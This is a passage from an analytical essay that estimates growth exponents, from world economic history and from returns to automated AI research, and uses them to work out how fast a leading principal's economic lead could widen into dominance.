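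The next table repeats the check for each decade, using the world output figures in Roodman's paper.

| Period | Growth required for a 2047 blow-up | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–80 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2000–10 | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 2010–19 | 5.6% | 3.5% |

*Yearly rates. The required rate is for the middle of each period, with B = 0.55.*

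World output is following the same pattern as population after 1975. It grew much faster than the hyperbolic path after the war and has grown more slowly than the path since the 1990s, but the post-war lead kept total output close to the path until recently. By 2026 the path requires growth of 8.6% a year, more than the world has achieved in any year since 1950.

The predicted date has also moved later. Roodman's preferred series gives a median blow-up year of 2031 with data to 2000 and 2047 with data to 2019, so over those nineteen years the blow-up went from 31 years away to 28. A forecaster who accepts the exponent should therefore combine it with the observed growth rate instead of adopting the date.

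Even the 2069 date depends on growth starting to accelerate again. The previous section's rule for a completed doubling doesn't fit here, because it requires growth to have sped up during the doubling, to about 4.4% by 2019, and growth was slower after 2010 than before. Applied anyway to a doubling that took 19 years, the rule would put the blow-up in 2060.

### Exponential modes instead of a hyperbola

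*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the same history without a scale exponent, as three modes of steady growth over the past two million years. World product doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each new mode starts as a small sector that grows at its own faster rate inside the old economy, and total growth speeds up only when this sector becomes large. New modes appear when the economy becomes big enough to make them possible, so size affects growth only at a few thresholds.

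Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favours Hanson less than it seems to, because his model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. In the debate under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Hanson, like most other writers on long-run growth, doesn't specify how random errors arise, which makes it unclear what a better fit means.

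Hanson's model also overpredicts recent growth. It puts the crossover from farming to industry in 2020 and predicts growth of about 5.5% a year at that point, halfway between the rates of the two modes. The observed rate over the previous two decades was 3.6%.

Roodman conceded in the same debate that episodes of faster growth are quite plausible, since his own test had rejected the idea that the industrial revolution was just noise around a smooth trend. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are over. But he pointed out that growth could still become explosive if it comes in episodes. Hanson estimates that if the next mode speeds up as much as the earlier ones did, then within a century the world economy could start doubling every one to three weeks. Roodman added that a further mode could arrive days later.

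The two readings give very different results for the dominance calculation. Under Hanson's reading, B is zero within a single mode, so a lead never widens there, and dominance depends on who enters the next mode first. With a doubling time of two weeks, a principal who enters fourteen weeks before an equally large rival is more than 99 times as large when the rival follows. A forecaster would therefore need the length of that head start and could ignore B.

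### How much the ancient figures can support

Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the post that started this debate, doubts that the ancient data are good enough to estimate any exponent. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700, the confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth. He added that this result was also worth little because the data are so poor. Even in the 1970s, he said, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

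A commenter who disagreed with him suggested a simpler test. If population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold before year 1. That is far more than any error in the data could explain, so growth must have accelerated before the industrial revolution. But the test depends heavily on the estimate for year 1. Taagepera lists published estimates of 150 to 300 million for that date, and the mean estimate for 1700 is 635 million. If the true figure for year 1 is 150 million, constant growth implies a rise of nearly 5,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, against about 40-fold in the data, and the commenter is right. If it is 300 million, constant growth implies a rise of about 80-fold, almost exactly the rise the data then show, and B before 1700 could be zero.

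Roodman tested how much errors of this kind would change his estimate of B. Lowering all past output figures together, by the most at the earliest dates, gave 0.49, and raising them together gave 0.62. He also switched to another economist's estimates of ancient income, which lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 in a series ending in 2000. These checks are reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but they do not cover the case where the figure for one date is too low and its neighbours are right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously. Roodman wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

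Garfinkel's other objection is that, even with accurate data, one equation with constant parameters is unlikely to describe foraging, farming and industrial societies, because they seem to him to have grown in such different ways. Farmers, for example, grew by clearing land and spreading crops and had almost no organised research. He also suspects that part of the population surge after 1500 came from a single event, the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World. Roodman agreed that complexity matters but thought it still useful to compare a simple outside view with expert narratives, which have their own blind spots.

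### Steady growth and falling fertility

The most reliable data give the least support to a positive exponent. American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. World output grew 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, so if B were 0.55, its growth rate should have roughly quadrupled. Instead, the rate fell from 4.6% a year in the 1950s to 3.5% in the 2010s. World output doubled almost four times in those seven decades, out of about fifteen and a half doublings since 10,000 BCE, so about a quarter of recorded growth, measured in doublings, shows no acceleration.

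Roodman replies that economists have no good explanation for the steadiness, since their standard models assume it. The most plausible source is population growth, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while economic growth per person continued as before. Without a theory that explains the steadiness, he argues, we can't rule out that the two steady centuries are a temporary deviation from accelerating growth. This is a fair point, but it gives no reason to expect the acceleration to resume.

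Growth may have stopped accelerating because falling fertility weakened the loop in which extra output led to more people and so to more ideas. Roodman's own fit to population puts the median blow-up in 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. But in his summary of the research, he argues that total output has slowed less than population, partly because countries such as China are catching up, and that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another burst.

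He has a further answer to the argument that new ideas are becoming harder to find. Research can become less productive while growth still accelerates, because a larger economy can spend more on it. Suppose that output can be reinvested in everything that produces it, including labour and technology. Roodman then links B to φ, which measures how the gain in technology from a given amount of research spending changes as technology advances:

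φ = 2B − 1 / (2B)

If φ is zero, the gain stays the same, and if it is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. B = 0.55 gives φ = 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so the data show no clear sign that ideas became harder to find over twelve thousand years. But Roodman obtains a φ of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, using a method by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and his formula then gives B = 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but a leader 50% ahead would need about nine current doubling times to reach 99 to 1, compared with 2.6 at B = 0.55.

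### Choosing a value

For the economy as it now works, the best-supported exponent is zero, since the growth rate has not risen with the economy's size for seventy years. The historical estimate becomes relevant if output can again produce more of everything that drives growth, including labour. In that case, a reasonable choice from the historical record is 0.55, with a range of about 0.4 to 0.65, which covers Roodman's four datasets and his checks on the ancient figures. Over that range, a lead of 1.5 takes between about 2.2 and 3.5 current doubling times to reach 99 to 1. A lower value such as 0.15 is worth calculating separately for readers who trust the recent record on research more than the ancient record on growth.

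Exponents of 1 or more come from population data alone and vary greatly with the period and the method, so they are a poor basis for forecasting output. Averaging the dates from the different cases would also be a mistake, because B = 0 gives no date. Roodman suggests that adding even a small weight on accelerating growth to a conventional forecast greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes.

All these exponents describe the world as a whole. Roodman's model has a single global production process, so an invention raises productivity everywhere at once. Taagepera's theory requires only that major innovations spread between the large populations of Eurasia in much less time than population took to double. After the year 400, doubling took about a thousand years. If ideas spread like this, regional shares need not change, but if ideas stayed where people discovered them, the largest region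 would pull away. World data can give the same B in both cases.

Separate series for isolated regions could help to distinguish them, but Roodman found that Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and that the series for the Americas before contact with Europe is too short and uncertain. There is little sign that a modern country's own size affects its growth rate. Garfinkel notes that growth rates vary enormously between states and that factors such as population size do not explain this variation well. In the United States, growth in total output has roughly halved since the 1820s, from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year, even though output per person alone has risen about 28-fold. The own-scale exponent b could therefore be close to zero even if 0.55 is right for the world.

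## Taking the exponent from returns to AI research

Unlike a country's growth, it seems, an AI developer's growth could depend on its own size, because its AI systems might one day do its research. If those systems wrote better AI software, which then did more research, the feedback from size to growth would occur within a single company. Studies of how strong this feedback would be offer another way to estimate the scale exponent B.

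The developer's software level grows in this loop. Software here means algorithms, training data, code and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a developer can put a better system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Most of the studies below therefore hold the stock of hardware, or compute, fixed and examine whether software progress could accelerate on its own.

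### The research equation

Economists who study innovation write technological progress as

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much duplicated effort reduces the value of extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always improves software by the same percentage. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles. Roodman's φ, which describes the same effect for the whole economy, corresponds to 1 − β.

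Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

This has the form growth rate = s × size^B, with B = λ − β. The loop accelerates only if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

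Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two exponents into a single number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since β = λ/r,

B = λ − β = λ × (1 − 1/r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

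They illustrate this with automated researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, which take one researcher two months, and the same computers can then run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers take three months to write the next six, four researchers take four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress fizzles out. Here r is 0.63. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the infinite series ends after eight months. Here r is 1.71. Since λ is 1 in the example, B is 0.42, and the earlier rule for a known next doubling gives the same eight months.

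### Two meanings of r

Writers define r differently. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also write their condition as a sum instead of a fraction. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under either definition, so a reader can put a value of r from one study into another study's formula without noticing the mistake.

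If r = 1.5, Eth and Davidson's definition with λ = 1 gives β = 0.67 and B = 0.33, while Ord's definition gives B = 0.5. If software currently doubles every six months, the blow-up comes after 26 months by Eth and Davidson's definition and after 17 months by Ord's. A research process with an r of 1.5 by Eth and Davidson's definition has an r of 1.33 by Ord's. From here on, r means λ/β.

The value of r gives the sign of B but not its size, so forecasting a date also requires λ. With r = 1.5 and λ = 0.6, B is only 0.2, and the blow-up in the same example takes 43 months.

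### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r while humans still do most of the research. If effort and software both grow at steady rates, the research equation requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, and measuring those two rates is enough to estimate it. The ratio does not determine λ separately.

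The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Eth and Davidson report that the research group Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and found a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard type. Eth and Davidson consider these four less relevant to frontier AI than the image recognition result.

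Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied a similar method in 2025, measuring effort by the number of different authors who published in a field. Their central estimates for three fields of AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is 1.89 for language models, and its 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 is the only one that lies entirely above 1. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for the third field is 0.38 to 2.71.

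The choice of denominator affects r as much as the statistics do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, doubling about every nine months. He estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow at 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. Counting experiment compute as a research input too raises the denominator to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8. Using all research and engineering staff in the sector instead, whose numbers grow by about 23% a year, gives an r above 4. All three calculations use the same rate of efficiency growth and differ only in which inputs they credit for it.

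The numerator is uncertain as well. Most estimates use training efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. But the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently systems run, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how closely the two sets of returns match. They also warn that the data come from years in which compute grew very quickly, and some improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a great deal of compute. If hardware stopped growing, r might therefore be lower than the historical record implies. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and fine-tuning, so they might understate r.

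### Reproducing the claim of a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues conclude that if r stayed near its central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their supplement gives the steps:

1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so B = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.
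3. A tenfold pace requires log2(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles training efficiency.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The formulas for hyperbolic growth give the same answer more directly. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / (B × the time left before the blow-up), so the rate reaches ten times its starting value when nine tenths of the time to the blow-up has passed, whatever the exponent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and B = 0.39, the blow-up comes at 19 months and this happens at 17.1 months. By then software has improved about 370-fold.

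The arithmetic is sound, but a λ of 1.40 is odd. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Tadepalli restricts λ to values of 1 or less, as do Whitfill and Wu. With the same r of 1.39 and λ = 1, B falls to 0.28 and reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months. With λ = 0.6, B is 0.17 and it takes 37 months. The conclusion that progress accelerates still holds, because it depends only on r, but at λ = 0.6 the time to reach the tenfold pace more than doubles.

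The calculation also omits any jump in the pace of research when automation arrives, which would shorten the time. It starts from today's rate of progress, which human researchers still largely produce. The jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a limit of eight hours. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than present ones, dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. If such a workforce made research eight times as fast from the start, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

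### Adding a jump and a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates both this initial jump and an eventual limit on software progress. The simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys of researchers and several other rough methods suggested that software progress would then be 5 to 28 times as fast, with one much higher estimate for more capable systems. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It assumes software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

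Forethought starts with Epoch's r of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it five times. Better training efficiency can produce a more capable system instead of more copies of the same one, which Forethought judges to be twice as valuable, so r rises to 2.8. Improvements made after training raise it to 4. Removing the growth in compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and removing the chance to find algorithms suited to ever larger machines lowers it to 1.7. By the time full automation arrives, researchers will have used up many of the easier improvements, so the final median is 1.2. Each step is a judgement, and some change the figure by almost a factor of two. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the median reflects this.

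The exponent is smaller than an r of 1.2 might suggest. In the simulation, research needs both thinking and computer experiments, each with a weight of one half. Automated researchers multiply but the compute for experiments does not, so only half of the usual λ applies. With λ = 0.6, the effective value is 0.3, and

B = 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 0.05

At that exponent, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. A leader that starts 50% ahead of a rival would have to grow about 10^22-fold to be ahead by 99 to 1.

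In the simulation, r also falls as software improves, reaching zero at a ceiling on progress. Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training efficiency above the first fully automated systems. It assumes that training such a system takes about 10^28 operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime's learning. To that gap it adds guesses about how far an ideal learner could surpass a brain that sees little data, most of it irrelevant to the job. At the median, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or about two orders of magnitude. Almost all the speed in a median run comes from the eightfold jump at the start, because the pace rises by less than half between then and the point where r drops below 1.

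Across many runs with different inputs, the simulation compresses at least three years of recent AI progress into one year in 57% of cases and at least ten years in 18%. It compresses three years into four months in 41% of cases and ten years in 12%. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to hardware and half to software, so three years of progress from software alone means six years of software improvements at the usual pace. Allowing time for retraining changed the results very little, because faster software can also shorten training. Forethought calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

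As with Hanson's growth modes, a one-off jump widens a lead only until the rival makes the same jump. At the median of this simulation, the exponent is too small to widen the lead much after that.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

In the standard research equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the equation's single level of software with efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform.

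Software can then fail to accelerate in two ways. If efficiency improves but the share of automated tasks rises too slowly, the tasks left to humans limit progress, because abundant work on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage on others. If the share rises but efficiency does not, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks, and the population of automated researchers does not grow. Software accelerates only if the returns to both efficiency and automation are above 1, and the lower of the two sets the long-run pace.

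His efficiency returns are 1.07, the ratio of 0.92 to 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The other three come from training and range from 0.99 down to 0.09. The lowest counts only improvements that work at any scale of computing, so the disagreement is mostly about how many of the past decade's gains would have happened without ever larger machines.

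Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with 50% success. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's own tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. He then divides by the growth of research staff and adjusts for how poorly one task substitutes for another, which gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure is fragile because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and including all tasks longer than one hour would reduce it to 30%.

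Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in the literature. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, only the capability returns did, so efficiency was the obstacle. In 7%, capability was the obstacle. He says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which held in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

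His definition of an explosion also includes very slow ones. With r at 1.07 and λ at 1, B is about 0.065. Starting from today's rate of efficiency progress, the blow-up would come after nearly 17 years. Reading "an explosion in about half of draws" as "dominance within months in about half of draws" would therefore be a serious mistake.

The next table converts the main estimates of r into exponents.

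| Estimate | Central r | Range | B if λ = 1 | B if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Epoch, image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Forethought, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

*Ranges cover 90% of the probability, except for Forethought's, which are the limits it assumed, and Tadepalli's, which cover 95%. Forethought's weight on experiments halves its B again, to 0.05.*

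Every central value of B is below the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from world history, and every range except the one for language models includes values of r that give no acceleration. If a fortune grew with the highest exponent in the table, a leader 50% ahead would reach 99 to 1 in about three of its current doubling times. With the lowest exponent, it would need more than 30 doubling times.

### Whether experiments need more computers

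All these values of B depend on the assumption that extra automated researchers can make progress without a matching increase in computers for experiments, though Forethought includes a limited penalty for the shortfall. Whitfill and Wu work out what happens when that assumption fails. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. It is above 1 if the two are good substitutes and below 1 if each is of little use without the other.

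| Compute and labour in research | Long-run B with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (elasticity above 1) | λ − β |
| In between (elasticity exactly 1) | (1 − γ) × λ − β |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity below 1) | −β |

*γ is the weight of compute in research, one half in Forethought's simulation.*

If compute and labour are poor substitutes, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many researchers there are, and progress slows as improvements become harder to find. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, B would be 0.39 in the top row, −0.31 in the middle row with γ = 0.5, and −1.01 in the bottom row. Acceleration in the bottom row would need a negative β, meaning improvements become easier to find as software advances. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly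 implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from wages, computer prices, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at whether firms switched to compute as it became cheaper relative to people. The firms switched strongly, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. But as models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they read this as zero, which means extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

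Neither figure deserves much confidence. The data cover only 27 combinations of firm and year. For lack of better information, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore the same for every firm and year, and they admit that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments reveal what will work at full scale. In reply to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu answer that this does not help if experiments must stay near the frontier, because the same algorithms also increase the effective size of frontier models, so the number of possible experiments stays the same. Better algorithms would help if AI became steadily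 better at predicting large-scale results from small runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales for some questions and that more research might extend this, but nobody has shown that such extrapolation works for most ideas worth testing.

Training runs are a related obstacle. They can take three months or more, so even as software progress speeds up, the time between model generations may not shrink at the same rate. Developers can keep improving an existing model between runs, or use better software to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method can go, and Ord's argument about feedback loops with turns of finite length also applies here.

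### Too many researchers, or too few

The research equation also assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Chan and colleagues doubt that this holds for a workforce of millions or billions, and cite Philip Trammell's July 2026 paper on the limits to running research in parallel. Some problems have to be solved in order, and physical machines can only work so fast. Economists have checked the equation against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates it would have to describe in an intelligence explosion.

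If extra researchers eventually stop adding anything, effort in the equation becomes constant and the growth rate falls in proportion to A^(−β). With a β of about 1, each doubling of software would then take twice as long as the last. Acceleration could therefore last for a while but end well before software reaches its ultimate limits. Chan and colleagues mention that r could be higher than the estimates because better software also makes researchers more capable, not just more numerous, and a genius may solve a problem that no number of mediocre researchers could. However, this effect is even harder to measure.

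At the moment there are too few automated researchers, not too many. The formula B = λ − β applies only when AI does all the research. Whitfill and Wu write total effort as human labour plus AI labour. If AI supplies a given share of that total, a 1% improvement in software raises the total by only that share of 1%, so

present B = λ × AI's share of research effort − β

This is positive only if AI's share is above 1/r. With r = 1.9, AI has to supply more than 53% of the effective effort before the loop can accelerate by itself. The threshold is 72% with r = 1.39, the average behind the 17-month figure, and 83% with r = 1.2. Below the threshold, progress can speed up if developers buy more computers and hire more people, but otherwise it would slow down.

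Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), study when AI becomes able to accelerate its own progress without growth in human labour or compute. Chan and colleagues, who draw on that work, judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached this threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The nearest published indicator is Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a share of tasks, not of effective effort, so it cannot be used directly in the formula, but it does show how quickly the share could change.

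### Feedback between software and other industries

A loop that is too weak in software alone might still be strong enough when it includes other fields. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, July 2026) models AI as one sector in an economy whose sectors improve each other's productivity. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that an explosion could in principle happen if both software and hardware research were automated quickly enough, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Tadepalli adds that the speed of automation is central to this result.

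A simplified case shows how two fields can help each other. Suppose the number of automated researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the efficiency of chips, and that these researchers improve both. Give both fields the same λ, and let Q be the cumulative effort after allowing for duplication. Software then grows in proportion to Q^(1/β) with its own β, and chips with theirs. Multiplying the two and raising the product to the power λ gives the rate at which Q increases:

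dQ/dt = constant × Q^(r of software + r of hardware)

Q becomes infinite in finite time if the two returns add up to more than 1. With r = 0.7 in each field, research in either one alone would slow down, but the returns sum to 1.4, so research in both together would accelerate. A forecaster who counts only software could therefore rule out an explosion too soon.

However, this case assumes that better chips replace the old ones immediately. A developer has to pay for new chips and factories have to make them, so the combined feedback loop is limited by the speed of manufacturing. The extra feedback makes acceleration more likely, but much slower than the software figures suggest. It also makes ownership matter more, because a developer whose researchers design a better chip may share the benefit with the chip's manufacturer and everyone who buys it.

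### From better software to a larger share of wealth

The exponents in this section describe growth in the level of software A, which measures how much research a fixed stock of compute can do, and not yet growth in wealth. A developer whose software improves a thousandfold does not become a thousand times as rich, because the extra AI labour has to produce something that customers will pay for, and much of what they want also needs land, energy, machines and materials. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and legal approval take time.

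The conversion also requires κ, the percentage by which a principal's output rises when its software improves by 1%, so that output is proportional to A^κ. If B is the exponent for software, the exponent for output is B/κ, and the current doubling time of output is 1/κ times that of software. These two changes cancel in the formula for the blow-up time, so the blow-up date stays the same. However, κ does affect the gap in output between principals. If two principals differ only in their software, the ratio of their outputs is the ratio of their software levels raised to the power κ. With κ = 0.5, an output ratio of 99 to 1 requires a software ratio of 9,801 to 1. With κ = 0.3, it requires a software ratio of 4.5 million to 1.

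κ is also unlikely to stay constant. In a factory running at full capacity, better scheduling software can add a little more output, but after that the number of machines limits output. If physical work is essential to an economy and its stock of machines is fixed, κ falls towards zero as software improves, and even infinitely good software would give a principal only finite output. Wealth can follow software only as fast as its owner can build more machines, so the physical economy's doubling time determines who ends up with almost everything.

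## Estimating how fast an automated economy would double

With B = 0.55 and a lead of 1.5, the leader needs 2.57 current doubling times to become dominant, whether a doubling takes a decade or a week. Varying the exponent across the range the historical record supports, 0.4 to 0.65, changes the time to dominance by a factor of about 1.6. Replacing today's doubling time with one an automated economy might have changes it by a factor of ten or twenty.

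### Today's doubling time

In December 2026 the OECD projected that the world economy would grow 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). The IMF had forecast 3.1% in October (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). An economy growing 3.2% a year doubles in 22 years. At that rate, a leader with a lead of 1.5 would become dominant in about 57 years if B were 0.55, but never if B is zero, as the past seventy years suggest.

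The choice of official forecast hardly matters. The OECD's September figure was 2.9%, which gives a doubling time of 24 years and a date about six years later. Which economy's growth rate goes into the formula matters more. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, which gives a doubling time of about 30 years. Using the world figure for the United States would underestimate the time to that date by more than a quarter.

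AI has so far changed these numbers very little. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if firms use it more widely and intensively. Even if all of that were added to growth of 3.3%, the doubling time would fall only from 21 years to between 18 and 20. We therefore can't tell from current data how fast an economy would double if AI and robots did most of the work.

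### The 30% threshold

Much of the debate uses a threshold from Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The report defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. The number comes from a colleague's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. The threshold defines a category and is not a forecast. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, which would shorten the 57 years to about seven.

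Davidson argues that automation would restore a loop that falling fertility weakened, in which extra output led to extra labour. In models built to explain recent steady growth, the number of workers does not respond to output, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Davidson found that a wide range of these models typically predict explosive growth once machines can do the work of people.

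In the models, growth becomes explosive if automation is fast and complete enough, but they do not predict how fast or complete it will be. A growth rate "above 30%" could also be 31% or 300%. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was highly plausible too.

### The cost of an AI worker

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments, includes a model that reaches the same threshold without technological progress. In the model, the economy saves a fixed share of its output and spends some of the savings on AI systems that do the work of people. If an AI worker is cheap enough, steady growth exceeds 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate an AI worker's cost from the price of computation and the amount of computation a human brain performs.

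A simple model of this kind, with round numbers, shows how the cost affects growth. Suppose a worker with $450,000 of buildings and machines produces $150,000 a year, and output per worker rises with the cube root of equipment per worker. The economy invests a fifth of its output and divides the money between equipment and AI workers in whatever proportion gives the fastest growth. Ignoring wear and tear,

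growth rate = 207 × (cost of one AI worker in dollars)^(−2/3)

Growth passes 30% a year when an AI worker costs about $22,000. At $10,000, the economy doubles every year and a half.

However, the model reaches these rates by replacing buildings and machines with cheap labour. An AI worker that costs $22,000 has only about $11,000 of equipment, a fortieth of what the human worker had. If every AI worker needed the full $450,000, the same investment would produce growth of only about 6% a year, and the economy would take about 11 years to double. Even if AI workers were free, growth could not exceed 7%. To grow much faster, the economy would have to reinvest more. If it reinvested everything it made, it would double in 2.2 years.

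### Payback times for robots

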